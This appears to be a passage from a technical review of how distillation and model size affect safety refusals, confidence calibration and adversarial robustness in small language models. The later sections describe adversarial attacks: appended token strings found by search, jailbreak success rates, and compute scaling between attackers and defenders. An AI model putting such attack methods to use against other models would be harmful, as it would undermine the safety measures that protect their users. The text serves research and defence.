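An independent evaluation, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), found much smaller losses when it compared all six of the January students with their undistilled counterparts. The students' accuracy at recognising risky content was 2.2% lower, and two measures of how often they refused to answer were 1.3% and 4.9% lower. The study calls the undistilled models "base" models. If these were pretrained models without much safety training, the losses may have been small because there was little safety behaviour to lose, although the change of language and test could also explain the small difference.

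The study also gives averages that include R1, so R1's own scores can be estimated. If the averages weight all seven models equally, R1 scored about 67% on each measure of refusal, while the distilled models averaged 59% and 51%. R1 scored slightly lower than the distilled models at recognising risky content, about 71% compared with 74%. Distillation therefore seems to have preserved R1's ability to recognise risky content better than its tendency to refuse.

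Further safety training more than made up the difference. The table gives averages for the six students.

| Measure | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises risky content | 74.0% | 83.1% |
| Refuses to answer, first measure | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Refuses to answer, second measure | 50.7% | 65.9% |

After this training, the students scored higher than the undistilled models on all three measures, but they still failed to refuse about a third of the time.

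*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an attempt to improve R1's students by fine-tuning them on safe answers that R1 itself had written. Many of those answers contained risky reasoning before reaching a safe conclusion. The researchers identified several risky patterns, including mild wavering over whether to help, which is harmless in itself and hard for automatic filters to detect. They concluded that training on it could lead a student to give unsafe answers later. Removing every example with a risky pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data, so they recommend preventing such reasoning when the teacher writes the examples.

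A repair must also preserve the student's other abilities, because a student that refused every request would give no harmful replies but would be useless. The same study therefore measured reasoning and needless refusals as well as harmful replies in students with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

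## Confidence and calibration after distillation

Deniz and colleagues assumed that off-policy distillation had made DeepSeek's students extremely confident, but did not measure any student's confidence. Other groups have measured confidence after several kinds of training, and their results depend heavily on what they counted as confidence.

### Three measures of confidence

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. This works well when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. It works less well for free text, because the model divides its probability among many wordings of the same answer. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, for example, these include "Canberra" and "It's Canberra".

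The tester can avoid that problem by asking the question many times and grouping the replies by meaning. If 35 of 50 replies name Canberra, the model's confidence in Canberra is 0.7. This takes 50 replies instead of one.

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. But the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its reply, so the same model could write "Confidence: 1.0" after all 50 replies, including the 15 that name another city.

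### A teacher that has seen the solution

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce, April 2026) examines the confidence that models state after on-policy distillation. In the methods it studies, the same model is both student and teacher, but the teacher's prompt includes extra information. In SDFT, that information is a worked example of the answer. In SDPO, it can be one of the student's own attempts that an automatic checker has marked correct. The student writes an answer and then its confidence in that answer, and it is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the tokens of both.

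Let x be the question, z the extra information, and R a variable that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The chances of success without and with the extra information are

$$\mu(x) = P(R=1 \mid x), \qquad \mu_T(x,z) = P(R=1 \mid x,z)$$

A calibrated student should state μ(x), because it will have only x when people use it. It can't work out μ_T(x,z) from x alone. If z were a random piece of information, the student's best estimate of μ_T, the one with the smallest squared error, would be the average of μ_T over all possible z, and this average is exactly μ(x). But developers choose z because it helps. Under that selection,

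$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mu_T(x,z) \mid x\big] \geq \mu(x)$$

and the left side is strictly larger for at least some questions. Even a student that learned only the teacher's average confidence would therefore be overconfident.

For example, say a student solves question A in 90% of its attempts and question B in 30%. The teacher, which has the solutions in its prompt, solves both every time and states a confidence of 1.0. The right confidences for the student are 0.9 and 0.3, which give an expected Brier score of (0.09 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.15. If the student copies the teacher's 1.0 for both, its expected score rises to (0.1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.40, which is worse, and its stated confidence no longer shows that B is harder.

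Zhang and colleagues also argue from entropy. If two methods of solving a problem are equally likely and the teacher sees a solution that uses one of them, its uncertainty about the method falls from one bit to zero. Training then pushes the student to concentrate on that method without having seen the solution. This explains why a student's reasoning might become less varied, but it does not show that the student will state a higher numerical confidence.

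The argument about μ_T also leaves out the possibility that the teacher uses the solution to mark the student's answer. In on-policy distillation, the teacher assigns probabilities to the confidence tokens after the student has answered, so it could assign high probability to a confidence near 1 when the answer is right and near 0 when it is wrong. Averaged over many attempts, those targets would equal μ(x), the student's true success rate. The teacher apparently does not do this, perhaps because it repeats the confidence in its prompt. In an SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the worked example ends with "Confidence: 1.0".

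The same problem could arise with a larger teacher, whose additional knowledge would serve as z. Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

### Higher confidence with a smaller gap

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on chemistry questions or on tool use, which means choosing the right software function for a user's request.

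| Model and task | Training | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | none | 31.0 | 89.7 | 58.7 |
| | SDFT | 49.1 | 97.2 | 48.1 |
| | SDPO | 80.6 | 93.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | none | 64.7 | 97.1 | 32.4 |
| | SDFT | 67.6 | 99.6 | 32.0 |
| | SDPO | 66.2 | 97.3 | 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | none | 33.8 | 83.1 | 49.3 |
| | SDFT | 45.2 | 88.2 | 43.0 |
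| | SDPO | 63.0 | 94.9 | 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | none | 54.4 | 91.1 | 36.7 |
| | SDFT | 67.6 | 98.1 | 30.5 |
| | SDPO | 68.0 | 98.5 | 30.5 |

Stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons with the untrained model, but accuracy rose more each time, so the gap between them shrank. On science questions, SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's confidence by 7.5 points and its accuracy by 18.1, narrowing the gap by 10.6 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score also improved in every comparison.

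Zhang and colleagues write that on-policy distillation "systematically worsens" overconfidence and widens the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Their figures contradict this for the tasks on which they trained the models. The figures show only that the students got better at those tasks while their stated confidence stayed far too high and drifted towards 100%. The same pattern can occur in the two-question example. Suppose the student states 0.95 for both questions before training, when its average success rate is 0.6. If distillation raises its success rates to 0.95 and 0.6, an average of 0.775, and its stated confidence to 1.0, the gap falls from 35 points to 22.5, even though the training target for confidence was wrong.

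Some of the differences are too small to interpret. The tool-use accuracies before training and after SDFT are all consistent with a test of 68 examples, so Qwen3-8B's improvement from 64.7% to 67.6% is two more correct answers. For two of the SDPO students, the reported ECE is slightly smaller than the gap in the table. This would be impossible if both figures described the same answers, so they probably come from different runs.

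The evidence of harm is clearer in one student's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer received a strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, SDFT lowered this figure from 0.396 to 0.085 because the model stated almost complete certainty every time. However, the figure rose in six of the eight comparisons.

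The theory fits the results better when the test task differs from the training task. Zhang and colleagues trained each model with SDFT on one task and tested it on the other, and ECE rose above the untrained model's in all four cases. Three of the increases were tiny, between 0.005 and 0.014. The fourth was much larger. After training on tool use, Olmo's confidence carried over to science questions, but its accuracy did not improve. Its stated confidence on those questions rose from 83.1% to 90.3% while its accuracy fell slightly, from 33.8% to 32.9%, and its ECE rose from 0.492 to 0.574.

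Zhang and colleagues also propose a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", under which larger and more capable models remain overconfident. Within the Qwen3 family, SDFT pushed stated confidence close to 100% at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but their results for leading models on the same chemistry questions are much more mixed.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
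| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 0.027 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | 80.2 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 0.106 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4 | 92.9 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9 | 99.7 | 0.278 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.7 | 100.0 | 0.433 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was well calibrated and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident, so a large model can avoid overconfidence. The differences between companies' models suggest that training affects calibration more than size does.

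### Training on the student's own success rate

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called CaOPD, which keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but changes the target for confidence. The student first attempts each training question eight times, and a checker marks the attempts. If six are right, the target is 0.75. The researchers replace the confidence in both the student's answer and the teacher's prompt with this number, then continue with ordinary on-policy distillation. Microsoft had used phi-4's success rate in a similar way to teach the model when to decline a question.

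The number of attempts matters because a single attempt can give a target of only 0 or 1. Students remained overconfident with four attempts or fewer, and more than eight added little. The method can also work without a checker, by counting how often the student's answers agree with one from the teacher. For Qwen3-8B trained with SDFT, replacing the checker this way raised ECE only from 0.266 to 0.271 on science and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use.

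CaOPD lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in all eight comparisons with ordinary distillation, with little or no loss of accuracy. With SDPO on science questions, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.141 and answered 80.3% correctly. A reinforcement learning method that penalises misplaced confidence had almost the same ECE, 0.143, but answered only 65.8% correctly.

CaOPD sometimes overcorrects and leaves a model underconfident. Qwen3-8B trained with SDFT and CaOPD got 50.0% of the science questions right, but its average stated confidence was only 38.2%. The largest overcorrection came when the researchers trained Olmo on science and then on tool use. Olmo got 67.6% of the tool-use examples right with an average stated confidence of 42.7%, and its Brier score was worse than with ordinary SDFT (0.331 against 0.294).

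A small average gap between confidence and accuracy can also be misleading. On tool use, the average stated confidence of Qwen3-8B trained with SDFT and CaOPD was only 0.7 points below its accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues call "exceptionally aligned". But its ECE was 0.228, so the model must have been much too confident on some examples and not confident enough on others.

The benefit is easier to judge against a constant guess. A model with accuracy a that always states a as its confidence has a Brier score of a(1 − a). Five of the eight students trained with CaOPD did better than this, while none of the untrained models or ordinary students did. The best, Qwen3-8B with SDPO on science, scored 0.134, against 0.158 for the constant guess.

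The results on unfamiliar tasks are also mixed. After training on tool use, CaOPD gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.358 on science questions, compared with 0.599 for ordinary SDFT. The model became less confident, but it was no more likely than before to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones (0.348 against 0.353). In the other three transfers between tasks, CaOPD did improve the model's ability to recognise its errors.

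### Agreement among repeated answers

Small models are not inherently badly calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They asked each question 50 times, grouped the replies by meaning and took the most common answer's share as the model's confidence.

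Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or a sentence. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A small model got more questions wrong, but its answers also varied more on the questions that were hard for it.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the pretraining loss. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of those answers would reduce its loss on new text, so pretraining should already have made this simple correction. But the model can make the correction only if it can predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. That is realistic for a question about the capital of France but not for a mathematics problem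 that takes many steps. Consistent with this explanation, calibration got worse when pretrained models reasoned before answering mathematics questions. They became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but many individual attempts failed.

The theory gives no reason to expect good calibration after training that does not use this loss, and many of the instruction-tuned models were indeed overconfident. Three related versions of Mistral-7B help to separate the effects of different training stages. The pretrained model was fairly well calibrated, and off-policy fine-tuning on instructions largely preserved its calibration, but subsequent preference training made it clearly worse. The two later versions come from the Zephyr project, whose developers describe their method as "direct distillation".

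Off-policy distillation uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so in theory it need not make a student overconfident. But the loss measures how well the student matches the teacher's answers, whether or not they are right. If a teacher gives the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time, a student that copies it perfectly will have 90% confidence in that answer. Training repeatedly on too few answers can also make the student overconfident.

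Training on a teacher's reasoning can improve calibration. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on up to 20,000 examples from each of 18 tasks. They trained one version on the correct answers alone and another on the same answers preceded by reasoning written by GPT-3.5, keeping only reasoning that led to a correct answer. They measured confidence by the agreement among ten replies. The version trained with reasoning was better calibrated on 12 of the 18 tasks.

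On the five tasks with the largest improvements, four of them arithmetic, average ECE was 0.059 after training with the teacher's reasoning and 0.506 after training on answers alone. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.105 when it reasoned and 0.122 when it did not. Training on answers alone therefore made calibration much worse, and including the teacher's reasoning prevented this. But Zhu and colleagues also found that adding the reasoning lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks, and that changes in accuracy and calibration had a correlation of 0.97. Much of the improvement on arithmetic probably came from getting more answers right, as it did for the students in *The Illusion of Certainty*.

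### A distilled model and its teacher

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with the 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from the updated R1. They used a language model to rate how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1. They also measured token confidence from the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which is high when one token is far more probable than the rest.

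On the difficult questions of HLE and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the student sounded more decisive and had higher token confidence than R1, even though R1 was more accurate. This is the most direct evidence that a distilled model can be more confident than its teacher but less accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran a compressed version of R1 and do not say whether it was the updated model the student had learned from.

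The student's tone was also a poor guide to its accuracy. Its decisiveness was nearly the same on LegalBench, a set of legal questions (0.67), as on HLE (0.68), although it was right 76% of the time on LegalBench and 6% of the time on HLE. The ratings cover the reasoning steps rather than the final answer, so they do not directly measure calibration, but a reader could not have told from the tone of the reasoning that the HLE answers were much less accurate.

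The main score that Gani and colleagues report measures something else, how closely a model's decisiveness matches its internal confidence. For one step with decisiveness D and internal confidence C, it is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

This kind of measure compares how certain a model sounds with how certain it is, so a model that is certain and sounds certain gets a perfect score even when it is wrong. On HLE, the student scored higher overall than R1 (0.785 against 0.736), but this is not evidence that it was better at recognising its errors.

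The same study includes models that other researchers had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning in mathematics and science. These models started from the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so this comparison shows more clearly what off-policy distillation changed.

| Model | Test | Decisiveness, before | Decisiveness, after | Token confidence, before | Token confidence, after |
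|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| | SuperGPQA | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| | SuperGPQA | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Both models' answers sounded much less certain after distillation because they reproduced R1's pattern of self-questioning and self-correction. Token confidence rose in one model and fell in the other, which is evidence against the idea that off-policy distillation always pushes a student's probabilities towards certainty. Gani and colleagues do not report the models' accuracy, so it is unclear whether the more cautious tone brought the models' expressed confidence closer to their accuracy.

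### Reasoning and stated confidence

Learning to reason at length may help a model state its confidence accurately. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than non-reasoning ones and that their calibration improved as the reasoning went on. In a comparison that held the model constant, Qwen3 was also significantly better calibrated with its reasoning mode on than off.

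To test whether the reasoning caused the improvement, Yoon and colleagues gave ordinary models three examples of long reasoning about trivia questions and asked them to reason the same way. Calibration improved on both datasets and all three measures. The examples came from the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, so the reasoning style a distilled model learns can help models judge their confidence.

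*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Gemini reasoning model. These models often stated a confidence above 85% when they were wrong, and became more overconfident when allowed to reason for longer.

The two studies partly answer different questions. Reasoning models can be better calibrated than ordinary models and still be overconfident. The findings on longer reasoning do conflict, although Mei and colleagues found the effect most clearly on questions that the models got wrong. Confidence on wrong answers alone can mislead, because longer reasoning also corrects some mistakes. If the model was least sure of the mistakes it corrects, the average confidence of the remaining wrong answers rises even if its confidence in each of them stays the same.

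Mei and colleagues also had a model look for flaws in the first round of reasoning before stating its confidence. This improved the calibration of R1 and o3-mini but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse.

### The same model with three kinds of training

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, July 2026) compares off-policy distillation, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning more directly, using three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the same collection of mathematics problems. The first copy learned off-policy from correct solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the second learned on-policy from the same teacher, and the third learned by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

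Li and colleagues used a token-based measure of confidence like the one in the R1 comparison. They tested whether confidence ranks problems and solutions correctly, not whether it is calibrated, because the measure's values are not probabilities of being correct. For problems, they measured confidence before the model began to reason and calculated how often a problem it could solve had higher confidence than one it could not. Random ranking would score 0.5. For solutions, they had the model write many for each problem, then compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among the most confident 10%. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests.

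| Training | Ranking before reasoning | Majority vote (%) | Vote among most confident 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Off-policy distillation | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |

Before reasoning, the model trained by on-policy distillation gave the best indication of difficulty. The model trained by reinforcement learning gave a ranking that was wrong more often than right on all four tests, although anyone who knew this could reverse it. After reasoning, however, confidence helped to select good solutions only in the model trained by reinforcement learning, and it made the vote less accurate in both distilled models.

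Three of the four tests are small, so the averages are uncertain, but the result was the same on MATH-500, the largest. On that test, using confidence raised the reinforcement learning model's score by 3.5 points and lowered the off-policy student's by 2.2 points and the on-policy student's by 3.2.

Confidence during reasoning was still useful in the distilled models. When Li and colleagues stopped the least confident solutions early and used only 30% of the usual tokens, the off-policy student's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. In the on-policy student, confidence early in a solution helped distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, but later on, wrong solutions could have higher confidence than right ones. Averaging confidence over the whole solution can therefore hide the useful early signal.

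### Guessing when the answer is unknown

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, which is a practical side of calibration. The test has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models have no search tool and are told in the prompt that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than a wrong answer.

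If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model declines a questions, the two main measures are

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not get fully right. The index is positive only if the model gives more right answers than wrong ones.

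In the Claude family, the small model guessed less than the large ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a hallucination rate of 28% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 48% for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus. Jackson and colleagues put Haiku's hallucination rate at 26% and its accuracy at 16%, compared with 36% accuracy for Opus.

Those figures imply that Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and Opus about 31, but Haiku also gave far fewer right answers. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 42% of Haiku's were right, compared with 54% of Opus's. Although Haiku was better at declining questions it could not answer, users had less reason to trust the answers it did give.

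By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found hallucination rates of 80% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B and 82% for Qwen3.5 9B. The 4B model got 12.8% of the questions right and had an index of −57, so it gave about 70 wrong answers per 100 questions.

The larger Qwen3.5 27B did better, with an index of −42. Most or all of that improvement could come from answering more questions correctly. An accuracy of about 21% would produce that index even if the model still guessed wrongly on 80% of the questions it could not answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that the largest Qwen3.5 model was more accurate than its predecessor, Qwen3 235B, but showed little improvement in hallucination rate.

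An overall score can hide these differences. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched versions of GPT-5 on its general index of ability. On AA-Omniscience, Qwen scored −42 and Gemma scored −45, while GPT-5 scored −10 at both its low and medium reasoning settings.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that, across all models, accuracy rises strongly with size but the hallucination rate does not track size. The contrast between Haiku and the small Qwen models fits this pattern and suggests that developers can train a small model to decline to answer. None of these results isolates the effect of distillation, because Artificial Analysis compared finished products without controlling for how developers trained them.

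A model can also easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model that declined every question would have an index of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

Leading models have since improved on both measures. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best index in the revision, 54, compared with a best of 4.8 in the 2025 paper, and its hallucination rate is 11%. Contamination from the published questions probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the average difference between scores on public and private questions was only 0.2 points across the 86 models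 tested for the revision.

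## Robustness across sizes within model families

A model family consists of models that one developer builds in several sizes, usually with the same architecture and similar data. Comparing them helps separate the effect of size from that of training, which comparisons between companies' products cannot do. If the small models in a family match the large ones on clean inputs but fail more often under attack, size is a likely reason.

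### Attacks on Pythia and Qwen2.5

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on models from two families. Pythia is a set of ten research models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens. Qwen2.5 is a more capable family from Alibaba, and the researchers used its models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

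They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer, which scores every possible next token, with one that chooses between two labels. They then fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples of one task. Even a tiny model can do well on tasks this simple, so large and small models often had similar clean scores. The table gives the lowest clean accuracies of the smallest and largest models. (The new last layer has fewer parameters, so the Pythia classifiers range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion.)

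| Task | Pythia, 7.6 million | Pythia, 11.6 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this email spam? | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Is this film review positive? | 86.1 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| Which reply is more helpful? | 60.9 | 60.9 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
| Which reply is less harmful? | 59.4 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 71.0 |
| Do these passwords match? | 99.5 | 99.5 | – | – |
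| Which word is longer? | 87.6 | 96.0 | – | – |

The attacks add a short string of tokens to a text without changing the right answer. One attack picks the tokens at random, and two others search for tokens that make a wrong label more likely. Howe and colleagues measure the attack success rate, which counts only the examples a model classified correctly beforehand:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{right before the attack}}$$

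This is the share of the clean score that a model loses, as long as the attack does not turn any wrong answers into right ones.

Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the stronger search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When models compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference to robustness, although the largest model's clean score was 8 points higher than the smallest's.

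Film reviews are not an ideal test of parity for Pythia, because the largest model was also 9 points more accurate on clean reviews. The Qwen2.5 results are more useful because the smallest and largest models were only 1.5 points apart on clean reviews. The larger Qwen2.5 models still appeared somewhat harder to attack. They also had an advantage in judging which reply was less harmful, but none on spam and no clear one in judging helpfulness.

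Size generally affected robustness less in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to Qwen2.5's narrower range of sizes, but they also suspect that its pretraining data contributed, because larger models had written much of it. If they are right, learning from larger models' text made the small models more robust relative to the large ones. They did not test this idea, and Qwen2.5 also trained on far more text than Pythia, up to 18 trillion tokens.

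The trend was steadier when Howe and colleagues tested whether Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models would refuse harmful requests. Each model resisted the attack better than the next smaller one. However, their refusal rates already differed widely before any attack, with the 0.5-billion-parameter model refusing 55.6% of the requests and the 14-billion-parameter model refusing 98.1%. Howe and colleagues think size helped because these models had received safety training, and larger models learn more from each training example.

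Earlier research is also mixed. Howe and colleagues cite work in which people found larger models somewhat harder to provoke into harmful answers, and other work in which filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often worked better against larger models.

### What adversarial training adds at each size

In adversarial training, developers attack a model by altering its inputs, then train it to give the right answers to the altered inputs. In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of a classifier, added 200 altered examples to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. They made the attack stronger as training went on.

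On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, and clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. On spam, a small amount of this training improved robustness far more than a fiftyfold increase in model size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes more computation in a larger model, so small models reached the same level with less computation overall. To keep total computation similar, Howe and colleagues gave the largest Pythia model 5 rounds and the smallest 60.

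The larger models may have needed fewer examples partly because they were more robust to begin with. Howe and colleagues report that all sizes within a family improved at similar rates, and that large models that began with an advantage kept it but did not extend it. A model that starts at a 40% attack success rate will reach 5% sooner than one that starts at 90%, even if both learn equally fast.

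Size mattered more when the attack changed after training. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against attack strings at the end of the text, then tested them with the strings placed 90% of the way through. On spam detection, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. The smallest Qwen2.5 model resisted the attack on spam detection but not on the harder task of judging which reply was less harmful. No Pythia model reliably resisted the attack when the string came at the beginning.

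The result also depended on the attack used in training. Training against random strings cut the stronger search's success rate on the small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped the large models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models had been failing in simple ways that training against random strings was enough to correct.

### Extra computation for attackers and defenders

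An attacker can spend more computation by searching for longer. Howe and colleagues fit the relation between the success rate ρ and the attacker's computation κ with

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where a and b are constants for a given model, task and attack. When ρ is small, this is close to

$$\rho \approx 10^{b}\kappa^{a}$$

To illustrate with hypothetical values, doubling the computation doubles a small success rate if a is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if a is 0.5. Larger models often had a smaller a, so extra computation helped the attacker less, but there were exceptions. With one of the attacks on spam, a was larger for the larger Pythia models.

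Comparing costs across sizes requires some care, because each step of an attack involves running the model. A step against a model with 100 times as many parameters costs about 100 times as much. Howe and colleagues therefore also divide the attacker's computation by the amount used to pretrain the model, which they estimate as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. All the Pythia models had the same D, so the same number of attack steps is the same fraction of pretraining computation at every size. Measured this way, larger models were still usually more expensive to attack.

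Howe and colleagues then asked how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model with a given amount of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope s gives the answer to a useful question. If the defender doubles the computation spent on training, the attacker must multiply the computation spent on each input by

$$2^{s}$$

The slope was below 1 at every size, so extra computation favours the attacker for any one of these models. With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender doubled its computation, the attacker would need to increase its own by a factor of only 1.41 to keep up. This compares growth rates, not total computation, since the defender trains the model once and the attacker must use more computation for each input.

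The curves also shifted in the defender's favour as models got larger. Howe and colleagues suggest that a large enough model, trained this way, could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. That is an extrapolation from classifiers with fewer than 12 billion parameters, and it assumes the defender knows which attack to train against.

### The levelling-off near 4 billion parameters

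Deniz and colleagues used their aiXamine platform to test larger and newer models, which answer in text. They report that overall scores rise quickly up to about 4 billion parameters and slowly after that, and conclude that above this size, safety depends more on training than on size. The table gives three families' scores for altered wording, unfamiliar style and jailbreaks, along with the average of all nine aiXamine scores.

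| Model | Altered wording | Unfamiliar style | Jailbreaks | Average of nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 52.2 | 66.4 | 54.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 55.7 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 65.1 | 82.4 | 98.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.1 | 84.1 | 98.8 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 69.8 | 86.5 | 99.5 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 54.2 | 73.5 | 53.5 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 83.2 | 49.2 | 65.4 |
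| Gemma 3 12B | 68.6 | 85.5 | 49.7 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.3 | 86.3 | 48.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.2 | 49.2 | 67.6 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.9 | 86.2 | 58.3 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 79.4 | 55.4 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.6 | 88.6 | 47.8 | 74.0 |

Qwen3.5 fits the description best. Its average rises by 14.4 points from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters and by only 2.9 from 4 to 27 billion. But about 9 of those 14.4 points come from two of the nine scores, jailbreaks and made-up facts. Altered wording and unfamiliar style together contribute 3.2 points. The jailbreak score reaches 98.6 at 4 billion parameters and can hardly go higher, so the average was bound to rise more slowly after that.

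Qwen3.5's jailbreak score rose from 62.8 to 98.6 between the 2B and 4B models. Size probably does not explain this jump, because neither Gemma 3 nor Llama 3 has a similar one, and their largest models scored lower on jailbreaks than their smallest. Qwen3.5's score for harmful requests fell from 96.3 to 85.2 between the same two models because the 4B model did badly on two tests that use automatic content filters. Both changes could occur if the larger Qwen3.5 models wrote out their reasoning, since unfinished replies usually count as safe and filters may penalise quoted text.

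Scores for altered wording keep rising past 4 billion parameters in the other families. Gemma 3 gained 7.9 points from 1 to 4 billion parameters and 6.5 from 4 to 12 billion, or about 4 points per doubling each time, then dropped slightly at 27 billion. Llama's score rose by 23.7 points from 3 to 70 billion, although those models come from different releases. In the newer Gemma 4 family, the score rose from 61.1 for the small E4B model to 75.2 for the 31B model.

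Part of the apparent levelling-off may also come from comparing models by parameter count instead of by doublings. Going from 1 to 4 billion parameters takes two doublings and adds 3 billion. Two more doublings, from 4 to 16 billion, add 12 billion. A score that rises by the same amount with each doubling will therefore appear to level off when plotted against parameter count.

The smallest models' scores are hard to interpret as measures of robustness. Random guessing would score about 46.7 on the altered-wording tests, and both small Llama models scored below that. Llama 3.2 1B also scored near chance on unfamiliar style. These models may have been unable to do the tasks even with ordinary wording, or may not have replied with one of the required labels. Some of the rise in scores up to 4 billion parameters probably reflects learning to do the task, but it is impossible to tell how much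 without clean scores.

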